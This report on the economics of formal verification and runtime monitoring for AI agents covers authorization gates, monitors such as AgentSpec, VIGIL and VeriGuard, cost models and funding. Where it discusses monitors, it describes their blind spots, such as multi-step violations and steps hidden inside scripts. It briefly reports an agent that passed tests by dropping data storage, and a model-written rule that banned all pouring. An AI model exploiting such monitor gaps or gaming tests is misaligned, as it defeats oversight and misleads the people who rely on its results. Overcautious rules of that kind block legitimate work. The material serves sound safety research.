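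The developers shipped the unproved Rust program instead of the Lean model because few programmers know Lean, useful libraries were missing, and the C code that Lean generates is hard to debug. Speed wasn't a reason, since the Lean model took a median of 6 microseconds per decision in these tests and the Rust program took 10. The developers also judged in 2024 that tools for proving Rust code weren't ready. AI systems have since become good at such proofs, and proving a gate used by many customers seems a good use of money, because the cost of the proof doesn't grow with the number of actions checked.

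In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) timed 100,000 authorization decisions for each of several sample applications and sizes. The median decision took 4 to 5 microseconds for a file-sharing service, with 99% under 10, and about 11 microseconds for a code-hosting service, with 99% under 20. These times exclude fetching the data and sending the request over a network, which in practice would take far longer than the decision.

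Cedar was also about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA, a rival system, and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, another rival, partly because Cedar has no general loops. The same restriction lets a solver answer questions about the rules before anyone uses them, in 75 milliseconds on average. In an AWS example, a company permits refunds of under $100 for gold customers but forbids refunds of under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The solver finds that the permit rule can never take effect. The design choice that made proofs possible seems to have made Cedar faster as well, contrary to the usual complaint that verified software is slow.

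### Delays and lost tasks on real agents

Several groups have measured rule enforcement on language-model agents. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid, one rule checks whether the target is allowed to get wet and stops the robot if it isn't. According to the paper, evaluating the conditions took an average of 1.11 milliseconds for household robots, whose whole runs lasted 9.8 seconds, and 2.83 milliseconds for agents that write code, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds.

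*ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that applies rules inside the operating system, for instance whenever a program opens a file or connects to a network. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) measures the whole route an approved task takes, including an audit log and saved checkpoints. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) and *AgentBouncer* (2026) describe systems that settle most decisions with rules and send the rest to a language model.

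| System | Who or what decides | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec | Rules | 1.1 to 2.8 ms per evaluation |
| ActPlane | Rules in the operating system | 1.9% to 8.4% of running time |
| AI-SDLC | Rules, with log and checkpoints | 33 ms per task |
| Agent-Sentry | Rules, plus a model for 3.1% of decisions | 0.07 s per run |
| AgentBouncer | Rules, plus about 8 model decisions per run | 48 s per run (79%) |

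A single turn of a language model takes 2 to 10 seconds, according to *ActPlane*, so an agent's user would not notice a few milliseconds of rule evaluation. Most of the delay comes from calling another model to evaluate the action. *AgentBouncer* reports that AgentSentinel, a system that calls a model about 64 times per run, more than quadrupled both running time and cost. Comparable figures are scarce, though. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no overhead measurements for five of six monitoring systems.

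Lost work may be a bigger drawback of enforcement than lost time. With AgentSpec's rules, the household robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in the test. Without them, it carried out 79% in the worst category, breaking and dropping things. But the rules also reduced its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%, so it completed about 7% fewer of them. That is close to the 10% performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive for a language model.

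Blocking bad actions can also help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports this result on a benchmark where such actions silently corrupted data that the agent needed later. A rule still blocks useful work if it is too broad, but it saves work when it stops a mistake the agent couldn't have undone.

Overly broad rules are a particular risk when a language model writes the rules. OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules that stopped 87% of risky code and 96% of a robot's risky tasks, but one rule banned all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering plants. No proof about the rule engine would reveal this problem, because the engine would be enforcing the rule correctly.

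### What a rule about one action gives up

A proof about a gate guarantees that every approved action satisfied the rules, provided the gate received accurate data, but not that the actions are harmless together. An agent limited to refunds of under $500 could send a customer ten refunds of $400. Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so to prevent this, the application would have to supply a running total and the company would have to think to write a rule limiting it. AWS's gateway also checks only the tool calls that pass through it.

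Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built a monitor that judges the whole history of a run. Their main example is an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. It estimates how the camera moved, then uses the estimate to find other moving objects. The rules require it to validate the estimate before using it:

whenever a step uses an item x that needs validation, an earlier step has validated x.

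In the recorded run, the agent skipped the validation. Each step looked acceptable on its own, and the final output passed its format check.

The monitor turns the history and the rule into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to check whether they are consistent. Li and colleagues compared it with AgentSpec, with Progent, which lists the permitted calls for each tool, and with a language model that read the whole run. The test had 72 runs that broke a rule and 80 that didn't.

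| System | Violations caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The researchers built this test around the kinds of violations their monitor was designed to catch, so it overstates how weak simpler rules are in ordinary use. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark where a single call usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec caught 97% of violations and VIGIL caught 99%. Rules about single actions appear adequate when one action reveals the violation, but they miss about half of the violations in a test set with many multi-step ones.

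The solver took 0.27 seconds per run, about a hundred times as long as an AgentSpec evaluation but much less than one turn of a language model. A language model took another 4.05 seconds to translate written instructions into formal rules, which a company could save and reuse. False alarms would probably take more time. If a person spent five minutes on each flagged run, flagging 8 of 80 harmless runs would add an average of 30 seconds to every harmless run.

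VIGIL missed some violations because it monitors only tool calls. In one case, an agent ran a script that made an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so VIGIL didn't detect them. A proof about the script itself, as in proof-carrying code, could cover steps that rule evaluation can't. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that what the record of a run contains matters as much as what the rule language can express.

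Even a complete record covers only the past. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that a monitor checking one action can't account for actions the agent hasn't generated yet. An action may obey every rule and still leave the agent with only bad ways to continue.

### A proved fallback

Control engineers have a design for this problem, often called the Simplex architecture. A capable but unproved controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, proved controller as a backup. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards. The action runs only if the monitor confirms this in time; otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

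The proof is a short induction. A situation is *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the machine safe from there. The machine starts in a recoverable situation, and the monitor approves only actions that lead to another one, so the fallback can always keep it safe. Nobody has to prove anything about the AI itself, however complicated it is.

The monitor still has to be quick, because the machine keeps moving while it decides. If a car travels at speed v, the check takes time t and the brakes slow the car by a, the fallback needs a clear distance of

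vt + v²/(2a).

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 25 metres to stop. Waiting 10 milliseconds for a rule evaluation before braking adds 20 centimetres, while waiting 165 seconds for a proof search would add 3.3 kilometres. A fallback makes late checks safe, but a system whose checks are usually late would run the fallback most of the time, and customers would be paying for an AI they rarely got to use.

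Stopping isn't always a safe fallback. One AgentSpec rule written by a language model made a car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. With the same brakes and an instant check, the car would stop in time only below about 32 km/h. Both the fallback and the point at which it takes over therefore need a proof.

For office software, refusing an action is often safe, since an unpaid invoice can usually wait. But stopping halfway through a software update may leave a service broken, so the fallback has to restore the earlier version. In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) measured how much the response to a policy violation matters. Their system writes a policy as a short Python program, proves once that the program meets its formal constraints, and then runs it on each action. They attacked agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and tried several responses.

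| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent and let it plan again | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the call and let the agent plan again | 0% | 63.3% |

The agents completed 61.7% of their tasks without attacks or defences, so the best response did not measurably reduce task completion. The policy and its proof were available in every case, and only the response differed. A company that judged proved policies by the first row would conclude that they make the product unusable.

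Miculicich and colleagues report that successful attacks had already fallen to zero before they added formal verification to the other steps, so the proof could not reduce attacks further on this benchmark. It may protect against rare errors in the policy that the benchmark doesn't test. A language model still reads each action and extracts the values that the policy checks, which adds an unproved step and the delay of a model call.

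### Two hundred actions

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, one after another, to finish a job, and each action needs one check. The table shows each time per check multiplied by 200.

| Check | Time per action | Time for 200 actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof search, Yang and colleagues' average | 15.3 minutes | 51 hours |
| Proof search, Zhao and colleagues' average | 165 seconds | 9 hours 10 minutes |
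| Language-model judge, as in *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Solver on the history of the run, as in VIGIL | 0.27 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Rule evaluation, with an allowance for overhead | 10 milliseconds | 2 seconds |

At 2 to 10 seconds per turn, the agent's own reasoning would take 7 to 33 minutes. Evaluating rules would add at most half a percent to that time. Proof search, at 165 seconds per action, would make the job take 17 to 84 times as long as it would take a competitor that used no proofs. It would also cost about $100 to $240 if each proof cost what Zhao and colleagues spent per goal, which averaged $0.48 on one benchmark and $1.20 on the other.

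If 80% of the actions resemble ones the system has already dealt with, it can reuse earlier proofs and search for only 40 new ones, which takes 1 hour 50 minutes. The earlier proofs have to be general enough to cover new actions. For example, the system could reuse a theorem about every invoice under $500 from an approved supplier, but not a proof about one particular $450 invoice. For each new invoice, the computer then only has to check that it meets the theorem's conditions. With enough reuse, the system can prove a general check once and apply it to each action, instead of searching for a new proof every time.

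Batching helps when the agent can plan ahead. If it commits to ten actions at a time, ten provers can work in parallel and the delay falls from over 9 hours to about 55 minutes, or somewhat more because each batch has to wait for its slowest proof. The computing bill stays the same. A single proof for the whole batch might be cheaper if the actions have much in common. But if proof length grows with the square of statement size, as Matichuk and colleagues found for seL4, one proof covering ten unrelated actions would cost more than ten separate proofs. An agent that has to see the result of one action before choosing the next can't batch.

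Making only irreversible actions wait saves the most time. If 10 of the 200 actions are irreversible, proof search delays the job by 27.5 minutes. The other 190 can run as soon as they pass the rules, while provers search for their proofs in the background. If a proof fails, the system undoes the action and everything that depended on it. With an action every six seconds and a 165-second search, one failure could mean undoing about 27 later actions, so this works well only if failures are rare.

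Let N be the number of actions, r the time to evaluate a rule, P the time to find a proof, i the share of actions that are irreversible and h the share of those that an earlier proof covers. The total delay is roughly

Nr + Ni(1 − h)P.

With N = 200, r = 10 milliseconds, P = 165 seconds, i = 5% and h = 80%, this comes to 5.5 minutes instead of over 9 hours. The shares i and h are assumptions, but a company has some control over them. It can make a deletion reversible by keeping the file for a week, and a payment reversible by holding it until the evening. But someone has to label each kind of action correctly, and those labels become part of the trusted base. If someone mislabels customer emails as reversible, the system will send them before their proofs are ready.

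## What a proof saves: review, testing and slower code

The fourth premise is that the gains from a proof exceed the cost that remains. Some of those gains go to the project that pays for the proof. A proof can replace some of the human review and testing of AI-written code. It can also lead to faster programs, because programmers and AI agents can try risky optimizations knowing that the proof will fail if a change breaks the specification.

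### How much people still review

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads and approves before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests. They reached the target ten months later. The company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

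| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many went without human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

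AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is only a correlation, and the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Human attention was scarce, but it didn't limit the company's output, because the company let much of the reviewing lapse. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though many defects never lead to a revert, and reverts are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain.

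A proof saves reviewing time only for a firm that would otherwise insist on careful review, as a bank or a maker of medical devices might. This weakens the case for proofs as a way to save labour, because a competitor can save the same time by skipping review. Firms that don't insist on careful review would be paying extra for better code.

Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organizations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower when there were traces. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it comes from a minority who submit many pull requests. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024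 to below 30%.

AI reviewers are a cheap alternative to proofs and need no specification, but they take up some human time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether an AI's comments on a pull request are valid. A proof checker's result doesn't need this extra check, apart from the rare case of a bug in the checker.

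### What a proof takes off the reviewer

Reviewing code can now cost as much as writing it. In April 2026, the company in the 2× study spent $856 per developer on Claude Code. Each developer submitted about 44 pull requests, which works out to about $19 per pull request. Fifteen minutes of review costs about the same at the $70 an hour assumed earlier for an expert.

A reviewer looks for mistakes, judges whether the change is a good idea and fits the rest of the program, and learns how the code works. A proof helps only with the mistakes, and only with those the specification rules out. Kleppmann's claim that a proof lets the programmer skip review is therefore most accurate for changes that leave the specification alone. If an agent reorganizes a sorting function or makes it faster, the old theorem still covers everything the client cared about, and nobody has to read the new code to know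 that it sorts.

A new feature usually needs a new specification, which somebody has to review. A bug fix often does too, because a bug in a program with a valid proof is usually something the specification allowed. These changes grew fastest at the company, where He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied each developer's feature requests by 2.1 and bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. Proofs would therefore have saved less review there than the total volume of pull requests suggests.

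Encryption routines are close to the ideal case for proofs, since published standards fix what they must compute and programmers keep rewriting them for speed. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental library whose routines were all written by language models in assembly language, the human-readable form of machine code, for six processor families. Lean proofs show that each routine computes the right function and that its running time doesn't depend on secret data. The developers review the specifications and processor models by hand but don't review the assembly or the proofs.

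Amazon kept more human review when it verified the engine that decides whether each request to its cloud services is allowed. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes the four-year project. The existing engine was in Java. The team wrote a new one in Dafny, proved it correct, and translated it into Java to run. Dafny already had a translator, but the engineers who ran the old engine weren't Dafny experts and wanted code they could read, so the team built another that produces ordinary-looking Java. Translation took about a third of the project's effort.

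The reviewers had a technical reason to read the Java as well, because the proof covered the Dafny program and nobody had proved the translator correct. If the proof had covered the machine code, they would not have needed to read the Java.

### Testing moves to the specification

Another third of Amazon's effort went into testing and validation. Writing the specification, the program and the proofs took only the remaining third.

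The team tested mainly to find mistakes in the specification. Customers relied on whatever the old engine did, including undocumented behaviour, so the new one had to match it exactly. During 2023 the team ran the new engine in the background on real requests and compared its answers with the old engine's. They began with 0.1% of requests and moved towards 100% as mismatches became rarer. The comparison exposed unusual cases that the specification described wrongly. A proof couldn't have found these errors, because the program matched its specification and both were wrong. The team went through eight versions, and the last matched the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests.

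Proof thus saved little testing before the first release. The savings should come later, when a programmer changes the code and the specification is already well tested. In AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, gives the example of the index that tracks objects in the company's storage service. Engineers used to update it three or four times a year because each change needed such extensive testing. After they wrote a formal specification and used it to find a previously unexplained bug, they shipped updates every one to two months. Cook also says that before Amazon used formal methods, optimizations to encryption code often required months of review.

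These are a vendor's accounts of its own successes, and other things may have changed at the same time, but they suggest that the time it takes to release an update can matter more than the labour saved. A comparison of person-years leaves out the disadvantage to a competitor who tests for three months before each update.

Proofs can't replace all testing. Programmers still have to measure speed and test the trusted base and any unproved code, such as the part of lean-zip that crashed on a malformed file header.

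### How a proof allows faster code

Proofs can make a program faster by making safety checks unnecessary. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example from a decoder for Zstandard, a popular compression format. The decoder is always in one of 2ᵏ numbered states. Each state has a starting number b and a bit count n. The decoder reads the next n bits as a number v and moves to state b + v.

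With 16 states, a state might have b = 12 and n = 2. Two bits can represent 0 to 3, so the next state is somewhere from 12 to 15, which is valid. If a bug in the table set b to 14, the decoder could try to enter state 17, which doesn't exist, and read whatever happened to be in memory there. A cautious programmer would check the state number at every step, which costs time in the busiest part of the program. The alternative is to prove once that the table-building function always gives

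b + v < 2ᵏ for every state and every v < 2ⁿ.

The check is then redundant. Language models proved this and three other properties of the table in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

Proof also allows optimizations that would be too risky without it. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents optimized lean-zip, the verified compression library. When an agent changed the code, the project accepted the change only if the theorem that decompression recovers the original data still held. Benchmarks then showed whether the new version was faster. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate optimizations look faster in benchmarks. If each needed an hour of expert review at $70 an hour, checking all 20 for correctness would cost $1,400. With a fixed theorem, the agents can check correctness themselves by proving that the theorem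 holds for the new code.

Tests alone are a poor substitute for a proof when an agent is optimizing hard. Lorica mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store the data, and the result passed every test. A theorem about stored data would have blocked that change. But an agent can exploit gaps in a theorem too. The lean-zip theorem would still hold if an agent gained speed by compressing less, so the benchmarks have to measure file size as well as time.

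### Verified programs against unverified ones

The seL4 team aimed to stay within 10% of the speed of comparable kernels. The verified version of seL4 took 21% more processor cycles to send a message than the fastest unverified version. Because both are versions of the same kernel, this doesn't show whether the team met its target. More recent projects have done better.

| Verified program | Unverified program | Result for the verified program |
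| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's authorization engine | The Java engine it replaced | About 3 times as fast |
| SampCert | diffprivlib | More than twice as fast |
| con-leche | Lean's official kernel | 31% fewer instructions |
| lean-zip | A Rust compression library | 4.57 seconds against 5.77 |
| seL4, sending a message | Best unverified version | 227 cycles against 188 |
| Cogent file systems | Handwritten C | About twice the processor time |
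| ImperialViolet's decoder | Standard zstd program | One-tenth of the speed |

Amazon has published several figures for its engine's speedup. Chakarov and colleagues report a threefold improvement, a summary of a 2024 talk by AWS engineers gives 65%, and Cook writes that the engine is 50% faster. The first two agree if 65% is the reduction in running time, because taking 35% of the time means running 1/0.35 ≈ 2.9 times as fast. Cook's figure is lower whether it means 1.5 times the speed or half the running time, and may come from an earlier version or a different measurement.

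The whole gain can't be attributed to the proof. The old engine had been in use for about a decade when the project began, and a careful rewrite without proofs might also have been much faster. The optimizations were ordinary, such as better string matching and less copying of data. Cook argues that his colleagues wouldn't have dared to optimize software that handles over a billion requests a second if they couldn't rerun the proofs after each change. That seems plausible, and Amazon's rivals would have the same fear.

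SampCert generates the random noise that some services add to statistics so that nobody can work out an individual's data from them. According to Lean, SampCert's advantage over diffprivlib applies to one common type of noise, and Amazon uses SampCert in a commercial service. Con-leche is the proof checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent. De Moura compared it with the official kernel on Lean's whole mathematics library, so Con-leche's 31% saving comes from a realistic workload.

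The verified compressor lean-zip took 21% less time than the Rust library to compress 212 megabytes of test files, but it used more memory. Other highly optimized libraries were faster than both, and the fastest of them is unverified.

The evidence for verified encryption in production is weaker than the claims made about it. Cook says that formal verification made Amazon's implementation of RSA, a widely used encryption method, faster and quicker to deploy, but gives no figure. The developers of Verified Garbage describe its speed as exceptional, but nobody has yet used it in production long enough to show that it can replace established libraries.

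### When making a program provable makes it worse

Some people object that verified programs are slower or do less than unverified ones. That was true of several systems that people proved by hand, including seL4, the Cogent file systems and CompCert, whose developers all gave up some speed to keep the proofs manageable.

AI-written proofs haven't fully removed the pressure to simplify code so that it can be proved correct. The language models that proved the Zstandard table correct first had to change the code that built it, because Lean's proof tools handle step-by-step updates of variables less well than functions that return new values. The decoder is ten times slower than a program that experts have tuned for years, but this is weaker evidence because the decoder was a toy written to learn Lean, and its author hadn't tried to match that program.

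Writing code to suit the proof doesn't have to make the code worse. Amazon abandoned its Java code because exceptions and changeable data made it hard to verify, and moved to Dafny, a language designed for proof. The new engine did everything the old one did in about a third of the time. Its 2,751 lines of Dafny needed some 13,000 lines of specifications, proofs and descriptions of Java's libraries. AI now makes this kind of labour cheap, so a team has less reason to choose a slow, simple design just to keep the proof short.

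Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main encryption library, in Rust. According to the Lean project, the verification team proves the code correct as the engineers wrote it, without limiting them to a subset of the language. When engineers add a faster version for a particular processor, the team adapts the proof. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar method for encryption code in production, in which two AI provers complete the proofs and Lean's kernel checks each one.

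### Proving the program people already use

If a team can verify an existing program without changing it, as DeepMind did with Signal's library, the program can't become slower or lose features. The team only needs to change the code to fix bugs that the proof exposes.

Proofs about optimized machine code were still hard to produce in mid-2026. In July, ImperialViolet's author tried to prove that fast assembly routines matched simple Lean functions, but neither he nor several language models could get beyond tiny examples. By November, Verified Garbage had such proofs for every encryption routine that a widely used Python library needs. Its developers are specialists who built their own models of the processors, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better AI, but it does show that such proofs are feasible.

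The rest of the objection is about which programs a proof can cover. OSS-Verify's theorems cover executables built with the simple C library musl, while the heavily optimized code in glibc, which Zellic and V12 took on, needs a much longer proof. A company that wanted a theorem about the exact program it ships could therefore switch to musl, which is slower, or pay for the longer proof, which AI makes affordable in more cases.

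Multithreaded programs are harder, since neither project's method covers them. A company that released only proved code would have to run such a program on one processor core. On a 16-core machine, a job that divides evenly among the cores could then take 16 times as long, a far larger slowdown than seL4's 21%. Most companies would keep the program multithreaded and prove only the parts they can, giving customers full speed but a narrower guarantee.

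## When verified work beats testing and patching

A company deciding whether to pay for proofs will compare them with the cheapest alternative that works well enough. In 2026 that is ordinary development plus AI systems that search for bugs, which developers then patch. The fourth premise therefore holds only where a proof prevents losses that finding and patching bugs would not.

Before AI wrote proofs, Regehr, a computer scientist known for finding bugs in compilers, wrote in a blog post that people knew how to verify software but that the cost was too high for the benefit. He estimated that seL4 and CompCert cost well over ten times as much as ordinary development, and he found the benefit harder to estimate. AI has since cut the cost, but the benefit is no easier to estimate.

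### The break-even condition

Over a fixed period, such as five years, verification pays if

S + P + T + U < c(1 − f)L + R.

The costs are on the left:

- **S** is the cost of writing and reviewing the specification.
- **P** is the cost of the proofs, including failed attempts.
- **T** is the project's share of the cost of testing the trusted parts, such as the processor model.
- **U** is upkeep.

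The gains are on the right:

- **L** is the loss that bugs and attacks would cause if nobody used AI to look for bugs.
- **f** is the share of L that AI bug-finding and patching prevents.
- **c** is the share of the remaining loss that the theorem rules out.
- **R** is the review and testing that the proof makes unnecessary.

Kleppmann's simpler condition compared the cost of a proof with the whole cost of the bugs it removes. The factor 1 − f leaves out the share of losses, f, that bug-finding already prevents. If that share is 90%, a proof that would once have saved $1 million saves at most $100,000. AI reduces both the cost of proofs and, by improving bug-finding, the losses left for proofs to prevent, so cheaper proofs alone don't determine which side of the inequality is larger.

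The share c can be small even where failures are very expensive. *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, by the blockchain company Nethermind, puts the industry's losses at around $3.5 billion in 2025 and attributes only 15% to 20% of that to faulty code. Most attacks began outside the blockchain software. Perfect proofs of all the code would have prevented only the losses from faulty code, but those still came to $500 million to $700 million, which helps explain why Aave, a lending service, has committed to letting formal verification shape the design of its major new software.

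### A small business application

A hypothetical firm has an appointment-booking application of 300 functions and expects bugs and attacks to cost $20,000 a year. Bug-finding prevents 60% of that cost, and a full specification would cover half of the rest. The programmers make 50 changes a year, half of which alter what the application should do. These inputs are invented, but the prices come from earlier estimates: $33 for a reviewed specification of one function, $3.90 for a proof goal and $70 for an hour of expert time.

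The firm could instead prove only that no customer can see another customer's records. Suppose it faces a 2% chance each year of a leak costing $250,000, and f and c stay the same.

| Over five years | Whole application | One access rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | $9,900 | $280 |
| Proofs (1,000 goals or 50) | $3,900 | $200 |
| Trusted parts | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Upkeep | $18,500 | $1,000 |
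| **Total cost** | **$37,300** | **$2,480** |
| Losses avoided | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Review saved | $2,200 | $0 |
| **Total gain** | **$22,200** | **$5,000** |

Verifying the whole application loses money. Even if every proof were free, including the new proofs after each change, it would cost $23,650, slightly more than the gain. Verifying the access rule pays for itself twice over because the rule is short, rarely changes and guards against an expensive failure. If f were 90% instead of 60%, though, the gain from verifying the rule would fall to $1,250, which is less than the cost.

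### What it would cost to verify OpenSSL

Shared libraries look like better candidates for verification because many users benefit from one proof. The standard example is OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on OSS-Verify, estimates that verifying OpenSSL would cost about $220,000. Nearly 16,000 software packages depend on it, so the cost is about $14 per package.

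For comparison, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* extrapolates from seL4 on the assumption that effort grows with the square of a program's size. A program of n lines would take

20 × (n/10,000)² person-years

without AI. By this rule libcurl, a widely used library of 149,000 lines for transferring data, would take about 440 person-years even if AI made the work ten times faster. At the seL4 team's rate of pay that is $62 million, nearly 300 times Theorem's figure for OpenSSL. Much of the gap comes from the property. The essay's reference point is full functional correctness, while Theorem has narrower properties in mind, of the kind OSS-Verify proved for 123 libraries. The essay also expected AI to speed up verification by only 3 to 10 times over the next few years, which now looks too low.

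Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, shows what a narrow theorem might be worth. According to Runtime Verification's *The risk of open source code* (2026), a Google researcher found the bug in April 2014, after it had been in use for two years. An attacker could repeatedly read 64 kilobytes of a server's memory and collect any passwords and private keys it contained. Two-thirds of the web's encrypted sites were exposed.

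Heartbleed was a memory-safety error in which a program read past the end of a buffer. Such a read doesn't always crash the program, so a theorem would have excluded Heartbleed only if it counted the read itself as a failure. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by Cryspen, a company that sells verified encryption, sorts most bugs in these libraries into memory-safety errors, wrong results (for example, when a calculation fails to carry a digit) and side-channel attacks. A narrow theorem about crashes and memory covers at most the memory-safety errors.

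Suppose, then, that the $220,000 pays for the proofs alone. Allow another $50,000 for specifications, $100,000 for the trusted parts and $110,000 a year for upkeep. The five-year total is $920,000. If bug-finding prevents 90% of the losses and the theorem covers half of the rest, verification pays when

0.5 × 0.1 × L > $920,000,

or L > $18.4 million over five years. That is $3.7 million a year, or about $230 for each dependent package. For software that protects a large part of the world's web traffic, this seems a low bar, even though the calculation gives no credit for saved review and assumes that bug-finding works very well.

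The $14 figure assumes that all 16,000 packages can reuse the proof. The theorem may not cover a package that calls the library differently from the harness. If 1% of the packages needed a new proof as expensive as the original, those 160 proofs would add $35 million.

### The Nix estimate with slower progress

Theorem has also estimated the cost of verifying the software packaged for Nix, a system that builds and installs programs from a shared set of package recipes. It puts the cost of covering 95% of the ecosystem's machine code by the end of 2027 at about $134 million. The estimate assumes that the properties proved are narrow, that proofs are reused extensively, and that AI's capability at verification doubles every two months.

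A two-month doubling means a 64-fold improvement in a year. Recent prices make that rate more plausible. Between February and October 2026, the price per problem attempted by AI provers in the Lean experiments described earlier fell from $12.6 to $1.08, halving about every 2.3 months. But the earlier price was an average over several benchmarks, and part of the fall came from using cheaper models more economically, a saving that developers can't repeat indefinitely.

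If each doubling of capability halves the price of a given proof, and d is the doubling time in months, the price after t months is

(price today) × 2^(−t/d).

The effect of a slower doubling depends on when Theorem would do the work. The table starts from late October 2026, 14 months before the deadline, and keeps the total at $134 million for a two-month doubling. One column has all the work done at the final price, and the other spreads it evenly over the 14 months.

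| Capability doubles every | Cost if all work comes at the end | Cost if work is spread evenly | When prices reach the level assumed for end-2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | $134 million | $134 million | End of 2027 |
| 4 months | $1.5 billion | $250 million | Early 2029 |
| 6 months | $3.4 billion | $320 million | Spring 2030 |
| 12 months | $7.6 billion | $450 million | Late 2033 |

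The cost of a plan that waits for cheap proofs is very sensitive to the forecast. If the doubling time is four months instead of two, the plan costs 11 times as much. A buyer could still pay the original $134 million by waiting a little over a year longer for prices to fall, but the software would remain unproved in the meantime.

VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* reports that Theorem has raised $6 million. The company sells AI verification, so it benefits from optimism about it, but its record gives some grounds for that optimism. Theorem says AI translated all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean, with proofs that the translations were correct, using about two person-days of human labour. It estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years, or 350 times as much. However, a textbook is much tidier than a package collection, and the comparison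 of human labour excludes computing costs.

### Who pays and who gains

When Heartbleed exposed people's passwords, the losses fell on them and on the companies that ran the servers. OpenSSL's developers bore very little. With Kleppmann's s for the payer's share of the avoided loss, the condition becomes

S + P + T + U < s·c(1 − f)L + R.

With s = 1%, the annual loss L at which the OpenSSL proof would pay for itself rises from $3.7 million to $368 million. If L falls between those two figures, verifying the library is worthwhile for society but a bad investment for its maintainers.

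Most developers whose packages depend on OpenSSL could easily afford $14, but they benefit whether or not they contribute, so they have a reason to let others pay. Collecting $14 from each of 16,000 projects could also cost more than it raises.

Cheaper proofs make it more likely that a single beneficiary gains enough to pay for one alone, even if nobody's incentives change. A large cloud company that bears 5% of the losses would pay for the whole proof once L exceeds $74 million a year. If the total cost fell tenfold, the threshold would be $7.4 million. Some companies may already gain enough to pay alone. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon have all paid for proofs about software that outsiders use, although publicity and research are also reasons to do so.

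Governments and charities can also pay for verification. *Transforming global software distribution with Nixpkgs* announced €230,000 from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency for security and maintenance work on Nix. That would just about cover Theorem's estimate for OpenSSL, but the Nix-wide estimate is roughly 500 times as large. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that philanthropists should train verification experts around the world and increase the number of critical systems each expert can secure. If proofs keep getting cheaper, people who can judge specifications and trusted parts will be scarcer than proofs, so training them seems at least as sensible as paying for individual proofs.

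### Liability and procurement rules

Liability raises s by making producers pay for more of the harm. Two recent European laws do this, though neither requires proofs.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements, and its main duties, as adopted, apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and supply security updates throughout a support period, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. They can meet these duties by finding and patching bugs, so the act encourages testing and patching as much as proof. It favours proof indirectly if AI keeps finding new vulnerabilities, because each discovery creates work that a proof might have prevented.

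The act largely exempts volunteers who write open-source software and don't sell it. Organizations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines. A manufacturer that builds an open-source library into a product must check the library with due care. This puts the cost on a company with revenue, but a manufacturer can still wait for another to verify a library they both use.

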